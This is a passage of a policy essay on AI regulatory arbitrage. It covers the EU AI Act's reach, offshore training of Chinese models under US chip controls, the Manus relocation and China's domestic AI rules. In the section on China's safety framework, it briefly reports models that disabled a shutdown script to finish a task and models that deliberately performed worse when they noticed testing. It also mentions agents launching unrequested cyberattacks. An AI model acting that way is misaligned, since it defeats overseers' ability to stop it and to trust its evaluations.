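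This part of the article may cover far more than the Madrid bank. If someone in India generates an image with an Indian company's system and a friend shares it on social media in Spain, the company might have duties under EU law. The Commission's transparency guidelines say that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not be enough by itself to create these duties, but a ban on European use in the terms of service may not protect the provider either. Slaughter and May expect that some providers could respond by delaying or withholding features in Europe. Trying to block one kind of arbitrage could therefore cause more of the withdrawals people already complain about.

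### Models used only inside a company

The Act is less clear about a model that a company builds and uses but doesn't sell. Companies often do this for a time. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public. A company could also keep a stronger model private indefinitely and use it to help build the next one.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments for and against applying the Act to AI systems that a company uses internally. The Act covers providers that supply an AI system "for own use in the Union" and organisations in the EU that use AI systems, with no exception for a system's own developer. Its clause on output used in the EU could also apply if a company ran an internal research system in California and shared the results with staff in Paris.

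However, the Act covers general-purpose models only once a provider has placed them on the market. According to its introductory text, the duties don't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Article 2 also exempts systems and models whose sole purpose is scientific research and development, and research and testing before a release.

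Pistillo's own reading falls between the two. The Act would cover a finished system that a company uses internally, unless the system's sole purpose is scientific research, but it would not cover earlier development. Even if courts accept that reading, the Act would apply only if the company used the system or its output in the EU. A laboratory that used both only in San Francisco would probably be outside the Act as long as it sold nothing in the EU. If it later sold the model there, the Act's duties on systemic risk would extend back to the model's development.

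California's law on frontier developers requires large developers to assess and manage the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But a rule on internal use can't depend on sales, because there are none, so it has to depend on where the company or its work is. The firm in the example above could escape such a rule by moving. A government will therefore struggle to write one rule that covers models companies never sell and is as hard to avoid as a rule on sales.

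### Open-weight models from abroad

A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights for Europeans to download may have duties under the EU AI Act. Article 2 exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency duties, but it does not mention general-purpose models. Releasing a model for free can also count as placing it on the market if the provider does so in the course of a commercial activity.

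However, the EU has little power to enforce those duties. A market-access rule works when complying costs a company less than losing the market. A developer that gives its model away and has no office in Europe may earn nothing there, so it would lose no revenue if excluded. Its model also stays available after it withdraws. Siegmann and Anderljung thought in 2022 that EU rules would have little de facto effect on Chinese companies, which mostly sold at home or already made separate versions for abroad. Chinese models have since spread widely outside China, but they are often given away, which leaves the EU no sales to restrict.

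The EU can still regulate a European company that builds a product on such a model. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, describes a related kind of arbitrage, in which companies operate from permissive countries and reach stricter ones through intermediaries. If the intermediary is a hospital software firm in Lyon, French regulators can hold it responsible for what it sells. They have no such power over a criminal who downloads the same model, or over someone who wants text without a watermark. Hamamoto points out that no one has a practical way to force a watermark onto a model that someone else has downloaded.

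### Arbitrage inside the EU

Arbitrage can happen even between countries that share one law. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to set up a regulatory sandbox, where developers test a new AI system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, finds that member states want to set up their sandboxes early, partly to attract AI businesses and partly to get their own companies to market sooner.

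The Act's duties leave a lot of room for interpretation. If one country's regulator interpreted adequate human oversight more leniently than another's, a developer could choose the lenient country's sandbox and then sell across the EU. Ahern calls this "sandbox arbitrage" and wants the Commission and the AI Board, which represents all the member states, to issue common rules and guidance.

A developer might not gain much from a sandbox. According to Ahern, sandboxes can't relax the Act's rules, and completing one doesn't create a legal presumption that a system complies. The developer gets advice and perhaps saves time. Ahern cites research linking the introduction of financial technology sandboxes to higher venture investment, which suggests that even these benefits can attract money. But governments that open a sandbox probably also favor the industry in other ways, so the sandbox may not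 explain all of the increase.

Weak enforcement may benefit companies more than a lenient regulatory sandbox does. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and thereby kept it from enforcing the EU's data protection law. If so, those companies in effect had looser rules even though the law's text was the same in every member state. The AI Act could develop the same problem because it leaves enforcement of its high-risk rules largely to national authorities.

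### Arbitrage or fragmentation

Lancieri and colleagues treat regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or enforce its rules more strictly, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad. A company that finds the result too burdensome can leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China when they refused to follow its censorship laws.

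When many governments regulate AI, each faces a trade-off. Tolerating evasion leaves room for arbitrage, but if governments close the gaps by each applying their own law to foreign companies, regulation becomes fragmented. Article 2's output clause, for example, makes avoidance harder but also gives companies in India and Texas another law to consider.

Unequal rules can lead to four outcomes. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some arbitrage, or they may harmonise their rules. Companies may adopt one powerful market's rules everywhere. In the worst case, each country insists on complete control, and companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets.

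In the full article, *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri and his co-authors expect the trade-off to push countries with similar interests to form clubs that harmonise their rules. Members would avoid many of the drawbacks of fragmented rules without having to agree with rivals. But high stakes and differing interests make even this hard, so the article also describes a drift towards isolation. Cooperation between competition authorities shows both tendencies. Countries brought their merger rules closer together because a single regulator could block a large international merger, but cooperation began to break down as governments gave more weight to industrial policy.

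They thought a Brussels effect or a global settlement unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments see AI as a matter of security and economic power. They expected governments to insist on independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate only where the benefits were clear. The response to the EU's watermark rule partly supports them, since OpenAI limited its watermark to Europe. But Anthropic's decision shows that one market's rule can spread without any government agreeing to it. Their model doesn't assign probabilities to the four outcomes, and several could occur together. For example, watermarks could become global while rules on training data stay national.

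Reducing fragmentation need not increase arbitrage. An article from the United Nations University argues that overlapping layers of rules encourage arbitrage because they give developers more chances to avoid a burdensome audit. If so, some fragmentation does not protect a government from arbitrage, and recognising another country's safety tests could reduce both problems.

### Why some competition between rules is useful

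Differences between countries' rules aren't always a problem. Lancieri and colleagues describe a "benign fragmentation" in which the EU, for example, has stricter consumer protection than the United States and companies still operate in both. This allows for the fact that people in different countries want different things. They argue that it works well when compliance is cheap and companies don't depend heavily on making one product for the whole world. The second condition is harder to meet for frontier models, which cost a great deal to train, than for a recruitment tool that a company already adapts to each country's employment law.

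Competition also gives governments information. No one yet knows which AI rules work best, and if twenty countries try different ones, a bad rule does its damage in one country while the others learn from it. Companies' departures can also show that a rule is bad. If firms leave country A because its rule requires forty documents that nobody reads, the government should probably weaken the rule, and it would be misleading to call that a race to the bottom. A single world rule would remove this check on bad rules, and it might not be strict. Lancieri and colleagues worry most that countries will harmonise their rules on terms that companies have written for themselves.

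This argument is strongest when the people harmed by a bad rule live in the country that made it. Voters in B can then compare the new jobs with the harm and change their minds. But suppose a looser rule in B brings in business worth 10 and causes harm worth 30, of which 27 falls on other countries. B bears only 3 of the harm, so it comes out 7 ahead and has no reason to change the rule, even if it sees the results clearly. Competition between governments can improve rules on using AI to mark exams or sort job applications, but it gives B little reason to stop a developer from publishing a model that attackers will mostly use abroad.

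## Have developers moved to avoid rules?

AI companies have moved training runs, and in one well-known case a headquarters, to avoid government rules. These were mostly limits on selling chips to China or investing in Chinese companies. There is much less evidence of companies moving to avoid safety laws, partly because few such laws have existed.

### Chinese training runs in South-East Asia

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. During 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance trained their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. People familiar with the work said offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the Trump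 administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made only for China.

The companies could do this because American law treated owning a chip differently from using one. A supplier needed a licence to export an advanced chip for any company headquartered in China, even if the chip was going to Malaysia. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), repeated this in guidance in May 2026. But the bureau had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing power over the internet, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies therefore leased data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran.

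*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips of the same generation in Indonesia, which is enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. The number of deals is therefore a poor measure of how much frontier development moved. Alibaba and ByteDance are more important cases because, in Tan's view, they trained their most advanced models mainly on rented foreign chips.

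They had another reason to be in the region, since they also use its data centres to serve customers outside China. DeepSeek, by contrast, kept its training in China. It had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the American bans and was working with Huawei on Chinese replacements. Chinese law also bars companies from taking private data abroad, so any model trained on a Chinese client's own records has to be trained in China.

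Renting chips abroad was arbitrage, but some companies in the same business may have broken the rules. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), American authorities are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China itself, which would be evasion.

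### The American rule of November 2026

The US government closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect when it was published on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

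The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips. Centres that were already serving them must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. The bureau will decide applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or social media posts, because it doesn't consider them the same security threat.

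A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies are exempt if the required reports are filed. The bureau also warned that it might restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion. This is an example of Lancieri and colleagues' trade-off, since Washington reduced arbitrage by extending its own law further into other countries.

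"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, the limit equals about 760 of its H100 chips or 330 of its B200s. Tencent's 15,000 chips would be about 45 times the limit.

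Some room for arbitrage remains. The limit applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so a company might rent smaller blocks in unconnected centres. That would be awkward for a large training run but less so for smaller jobs. Tan had also warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent inside the United States, where a sale of chips to a local operator isn't an export. A bill to cover remote access in both places has passed the House but not the Senate. Chinese companies have probably preferred third countries so far because American intelligence agencies can more easily monitor computers in the United States.

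It is too early to measure the rule's effect. Moonshot's warning of slower releases suggests the access was valuable, though the company has an interest in getting the rule relaxed.

Offshore training shows that companies can redirect very large training runs within months. But they did so to get the best chips, which the rule denied them, not to avoid safety tests. The Chinese government's rules on AI services still applied to whatever they offered in China.

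### Manus and the reach of a home government

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Its founders developed the agent in China and moved the company to Singapore in July 2025 "amid US pressure", according to a summary published with Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

Manus probably moved to Singapore to avoid an American limit on investment. Since January 2025 the United States has restricted its citizens and companies from investing in some Chinese AI businesses. In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, and Semafor reported the next month that the US Treasury was examining the deal. A company based in Singapore would find it easier to raise American money and to sell itself to an American buyer. In December 2025 Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion, saying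 that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check whether Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus complied with Chinese law on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition in a one-line statement that gave no reasons, the Associated Press reported in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law". Meta had by then completed the purchase and integrated Manus's operations, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

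Meta undid the deal anyway. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. In August some former investors, including Tencent, bought it for $2 billion, but Benchmark did not take part (Caixin, *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer*, 2026). Manus also said it would delete some user data created since 29 December (AsiaOne, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). By September it was operating independently under its founders again (Caixin, *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses*, 2026). Manus had moved partly to get closer to American capital, but its main backer was now Tencent, a Chinese technology company.

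China had no authority over Singapore's company law or Meta's head office in California, but it had some power over Manus and Meta because both had ties to the country. Manus's technology came from China, and one lawyer in Caixin's summary suggested that moving the code to Singapore could fall under China's controls on technology exports. China blocks Meta's social networks, but Chinese advertisers paid Meta about $18 billion in 2024. Neither company has said which of these considerations decided the matter.

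The Manus case is limited evidence that governments can regulate AI companies that move abroad. China let Manus leave in 2025 and, as far as is publicly known, never ordered it to return. It acted only when an American rival was about to keep the technology. To impose a safety rule on a company that had left, a government would need similar leverage, such as control of the technology or of access to a market the company needed. China's intervention has discouraged Chinese founders and investors from relying on the "Singapore strategy", according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some founders may respond by starting abroad, before they have built anything in China that Beijing could claim.

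### Threats, delays and departures in Europe

In Europe, companies have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would try to comply with the planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and in September the company announced an office in Dublin. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, many from large European companies, signed an open letter warning that the Act could drive innovative companies abroad.

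Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reported in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) that 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had reached a value of more than $1 billion, and that 40 of them had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Those companies were founded before the AI Act became law and came from every branch of technology, and Draghi put much of the blame on a shortage of European finance for growing companies. There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer leaving the EU because of the Act. Mistral, the EU's best-known developer, is still based in Paris. Counting relocations also misses founders who chose to start in San Francisco instead of Europe, and nobody has a good count of them.

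Product delays are much better documented than relocations, but in the best-known early cases the obstacle was privacy law rather than AI regulation. Google opened its chatbot Bard to British and American users in March 2023 and to EU users in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information about privacy. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. It blamed unpredictable regulation, and its main dispute with European regulators at the time was over training models on users' public posts.

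Apple's case comes closest to an experiment. In June 2024 the company said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. The obligations covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. Apple offered the features on Macs in the EU that October, but on iPhones only the following spring. This suggests that the law was the reason for the delay, since language and general caution would have held up both devices. It doesn't show that the law made an earlier iPhone launch impossible, because Apple was campaigning against the Act and had something to gain from letting its customers feel the law's effects.

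### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The EU's decision to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties is the closest AI case to a government loosening its rules under pressure. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed a delay of up to 16 months for most high-risk systems. Its official reasons were that the technical standards and some national regulators were not ready, and that businesses needed lower costs if Europe was to become more competitive.

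The first reason alone was enough to justify a delay. Companies were supposed to comply in August 2026, when hardly any of the standards were ready. Without them, each company would have had to work out for itself what the law required, and small companies would have found that hardest.

The delay made little sense as a way to keep AI work in Europe. A company that sells in the EU would still have had these duties if it moved abroad, and the delay helps American sellers as much as European ones. It could still help European start-ups indirectly, since most of their early customers are in Europe and they have fewer sales elsewhere to pay for compliance.

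The EU also left the start date for the general-purpose model chapter unchanged, although the executives had asked it to pause that chapter too. If the EU had acted out of fear of losing frontier developers, that chapter would have been the obvious one to delay. The postponement looks more like a late concession to businesses that use and sell AI than an attempt to compete for frontier developers.

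### Token sales after American enforcement

There are few clear cases in AI, so studies of other industries help show how much activity can shift. One study covers initial coin offerings, in which a project raises money by selling digital tokens to the public. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that tokens sold by a project called The DAO were securities, which meant American securities law could apply to many similar sales.

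In *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026) counted monthly offerings in eight regions of the world from 2014 to 2021. Europe's average rose from 2.6 offerings a month before the announcement to 18.7 after it, an increase of about 16, while the average in the other seven regions rose by about 2. From the difference, they estimate that the shift towards Europe was roughly 14 extra offerings a month. Leaving out Switzerland, Britain, Malta and a few other centres of the industry reduces the estimate to under 6.

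The figure of 14 probably exaggerates the shift. Token sales were booming everywhere, and Europe started from a higher level, so the same percentage growth would have added more offerings there than in other regions. In the study's totals, offerings outside Europe grew about sevenfold, from 145 to 1,014. If Europe had grown at the same rate, its total would have risen from 109 to about 760, but it reached 1,008. By this rough estimate, Europe gained nearly 250 extra offerings over four and a half years, or between 4 and 5 a month. Its share of the world total rose modestly, from 43% to 50%.

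The data also contain little sign that projects left the United States. Sharma and colleagues ran the same calculation for North America and found a small positive number, whereas one would expect a negative number if projects had left to avoid American enforcement. They sorted projects mainly by place of legal registration, so some teams may have registered in Switzerland without leaving California. They do not claim to have shown that the announcement caused the shift. They also describe an earlier study of token sales, in which Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker found that restrictions in one country coincided with short-run increases elsewhere.

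### Venture investment after the EU's privacy law

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in European and American technology companies before and after the regulation took effect in May 2018. Like the AI Act, the regulation applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans. In the paper's first version, from November 2018, European companies had 17.6% fewer deals per week after the regulation took effect than the American trend would have predicted, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller.

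These results suggest that a rule may shift investment even if companies can't escape it by moving. An American start-up can begin with customers at home and put off dealing with European privacy law, while a German one usually has to comply from its first sale. At least in the short run, the results count against Abiri's claim that investment flows towards regulated markets.

That first version covered only about four months after the law took effect, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it. The comparison with the United States also makes any loss hard to measure, because if an investor moves $1 million from Berlin to Boston, Europe loses $1 million but its gap with the United States grows by $2 million. The study measured money raised, so it can't show whether any engineers or companies moved.

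### Carbon leakage under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is the closest parallel to an AI agreement without China. It set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for most rich countries but none for China, and the United States never ratified it. Economists call it "leakage" when limits in some countries cause emissions to rise in countries without limits.

To look for leakage in trade, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015) the embodied carbon in goods traded among 40 countries from 1995 to 2007, meaning the carbon dioxide emitted to make those goods. They compared pairs of countries before and after one took on a binding emissions limit. Countries with limits came to import about 8% more embodied carbon from countries without them, and their imports became about 3% more carbon-intensive.

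The total effect of imports may have been large, even though an 8% increase in one flow of trade sounds small. In an earlier paper, *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), Aichele and Felbermayr found that countries with limits had cut their domestic emissions by about 7%, but the emissions caused by what they consumed had not fallen at all because imports had made up the difference. If that is right, the protocol did little or nothing for the climate, even though the countries bound by it could report success.

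The timing makes the result less certain. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, shortly before many countries ratified the protocol, and its exports then grew enormously for reasons unrelated to climate policy. The two economists account for many other influences on trade, but two changes so close together are difficult to separate. Their data also don't show whether a European factory moved to China or lost its customers to a Chinese one.

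### How far the findings apply to frontier safety rules

Moving frontier AI development is harder than registering a token sale in Zug, but easier than moving a steelworks because the researchers can stay where they are. Offshore training in South-East Asia is therefore better evidence about frontier developers than any of the three economic studies.

How a developer responds to a rule depends on how much the rule burdens it. The export controls denied Chinese companies the best chips, which could have set them back by a generation of models, so renting chips abroad was worth the trouble. The frontier AI laws passed so far require much less. California's law on frontier developers has applied since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. This is the most direct evidence available on safety law, but it covers less than a year and fairly light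 duties, so it can't show how the same companies would respond to heavier ones.

A limit on the size of training runs or a long compulsory delay before release would be different because, like the chip controls, it would take away something developers value highly. If one country limited training runs only in data centres on its own territory, the experience of 2025 suggests that developers would be training elsewhere within months. The November 2026 rule offers a partial answer, because a government can base a limit on where the parent company is located, regardless of where its computers are. A developer would then have to move its headquarters to escape the limit, and even that may not be enough, as Manus found.

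None of these measures would bind a developer that had always been foreign. In the Kyoto case, emissions could rise in China even if no European factory moved there. Governments can reduce the equivalent problem in AI by applying their rules to foreign models sold in their markets, which the Kyoto countries did not do with imported steel. But this would do little about open-weight models that Chinese laboratories give away.

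## How does China regulate AI at home?

China's rules for chatbots offered to its public are stricter than America's, because a company needs government clearance before it can launch one. But few binding rules apply to a model that a company only trains, uses internally or publishes for people abroad. The claim that strict Western rules would push AI work to China assumes that China's rules are loose, which is more accurate for these models than for public chatbots.

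China has no general AI law. In November 2026 officials promised to speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). For now, most binding rules are regulations that ministries issue without a vote in the legislature. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on most of them. It also runs online censorship, so control of political speech has shaped these rules from the start.

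### From news feeds to AI companions

The provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They cover software that decides what people see in a news feed, a video app or an online shop. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and they may not use customer data to charge some of them unfairly high prices. Services that can shape public opinion must register their algorithms with the CAC. The legal scholar Angela Zhang gives an early example of the government's concerns in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In April 2018 the news app Toutiao was temporarily removed from Chinese app stores for circulating inappropriate content, and its owner, ByteDance, blamed algorithms that picked videos by popularity.

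Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. Anyone who offers a tool for editing faces or voices must verify users' identities, tell them to get consent from the person whose face or voice they edit, and label realistic results.

The measures on generative AI, which the CAC issued with six other agencies, took effect in August 2023. Providers must obtain their training data lawfully and respect intellectual property. They must also keep their services from producing banned content, including calls to overthrow the state. If such content appears, they must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter. Regulators acted before the measures took effect. By February 2023, Zhang recounts, they had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT, and that summer Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

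Since September 2025, China has required companies to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Companies must put a hidden label in the file's data and, where content could mislead people, add one that users can see or hear. Social media platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. The EU's similar rule took effect 11 months later. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement of AI rules intensified in 2026, partly because of the labelling requirements.

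The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is an act of the national legislature and ranks above all these measures. Its new article on AI promises support for research and better monitoring of risks. But it created no new legal requirements for companies, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

In March 2026, several regulators told organisations whose AI work may raise ethical risks to set up ethics committees to review it, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Outside experts must also review some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health. In July, rules took effect for services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They ban AI partners for minors, as AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports.

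People harmed by AI can also sue, whether or not a regulator acts. The Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI cases in autumn 2026. According to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026), a person harmed by generative AI software must show that the provider was at fault. Providers of more autonomous systems owe a higher duty of care, and the standard is stricter for robots.

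### What a company must do before it opens a chatbot

Suppose a Hangzhou start-up has trained a language model and wants to offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot. It first has to decide whether the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this test broadly, so a general chatbot almost always meets it.

The start-up then carries out a security assessment, either itself or through an outside firm. The assessment follows a technical document that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024. That document became the basis of a national standard in November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge applications.

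Part of the assessment covers the training data. Under the 2024 version, the company may not use a source if more than 5% of its material is illegal or harmful. Staff must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable.

The model itself must pass three content tests. In the main one, testers ask at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. They also ask at least 300 questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. Finally, they ask at least 300 questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. It may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that avoids politics altogether.

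The company sends the results to the CAC's office in its province, along with its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials try out the model and, if they are satisfied, pass the application to the CAC in Beijing, which can ask for changes. Once the CAC approves the service, it adds it to a public list, and the company must display the filing number. The company must register its algorithm separately. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing. An app that connects to a model already on the list needs only a simpler local registration.

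Chinese law calls this procedure a filing, but Zhang describes it as a licensing requirement because the company can't lawfully open the service without it. In early 2024, she believed China was the only country with such a requirement for generative AI. She also cites lawyers who found the security assessment notably more demanding than earlier ones for online services.

The content tests measure very few of the dangers that worry people about frontier models. They cover 31 kinds of risk, including threats to state power, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of privacy. The 2024 document also told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or help someone write malware or make biological weapons. But it set no test or pass mark for any of these, so a model could get full marks and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

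### Training, internal use and foreign customers

The generative AI measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The measures therefore don't require a Chinese laboratory to get the CAC's permission before it trains a model of any size or uses that model to help design the next one. California's law, by contrast, covers internal use.

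The 2026 rules on human-like services have much the same limit. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that the December 2025 draft excluded in-house use and products for overseas users. The final rules apply to services offered to the public in China, according to Jiang's *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026). A Chinese company could sell an AI companion to teenagers in Brazil without breaking these rules.

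For other countries, the most important gap concerns open-weight models. The filing procedure covers services to the Chinese public, and publishing weights for foreign programmers to download isn't one, so the procedure doesn't require a check for dangerous abilities before release. Most large Chinese developers also run a chatbot at home and have to put some version of the model through the content tests, but anyone who downloads the weights can undo the changes made to pass them. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, but as far as is publicly known, it did so voluntarily.

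China may soon have more legal control over which AI technologies leave the country. In October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The draft distinguishes between transferring a technology and giving foreigners access to a service that runs on it, and excludes some digital services. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* concluded that the controls would not end open-weight releases. Governments mostly use export controls to keep valuable technology at home, as in the Manus case, but they could also use them to hold back a model they considered dangerous.

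Because of these gaps, whether a company would gain from regulatory arbitrage depends on what it plans to do in China. An American company that moved there to escape safety laws would find it harder to launch a chatbot than in California. A laboratory that only wanted to build and use models privately might have fewer safety duties in Shanghai, but it would also face American chip controls.

### Loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks

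China's most detailed official account of severe risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published in three versions since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and describes the framework as the work of technical experts and policy advisers. The framework isn't binding, but a Chinese law professor quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) calls the latest version a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products.

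*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, added "prevent loss of control" as a governance principle. The framework also warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it introduced five risk levels, based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. For example, a program that recommends films to a few thousand people would rank low, and an autonomous system that runs a city's power supply would rank near the top.

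The CAC guided the work on TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which came out on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework describes risks that Western safety researchers would recognise. It mentions reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, and of others that deliberately did worse once they noticed they were being tested. It warns that AI agents could launch cyberattacks nobody asked for, and that AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. It says AI must always remain under human control.

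The framework also states that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that developers can't fix every copy, but it doesn't ban the release of such models. Its list of safety risks includes foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips and software, which shows that the Chinese idea of AI safety can extend well beyond accidents and misuse.

Chinese officials and their advisers don't all treat severe risks as urgent. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, accepted in a November 2025 safety report that people could lose control of highly capable AI, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers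 largely see AI as powerful but governable. AI Safety in China also found that national guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. Attitudes may be changing, since Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that the regulator itself had flagged loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology.

### What companies have promised and tested

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses and be more open about risks. At a summit in Seoul that May, Z.ai had already signed an international pledge for developers to set limits on the risks they would accept. Chinese law does not require companies to keep either pledge.

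Chinese companies have also published some test results, though not always in time to affect a release. DeepSeek made the weights of its R1 model public in January 2025, but its safety tests of R1 appeared in *Nature* eight months later, in September. The tests rated the model as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

State-backed bodies have also started to test for severe risks. CAICT's safety benchmark, updated in February 2026, covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China. But companies choose whether to take part, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited them to register. In an earlier round, CAICT found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking.

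Concordia AI runs independent tests of AI models. In May 2026 it reported that models had become better at refusing dangerous requests, but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

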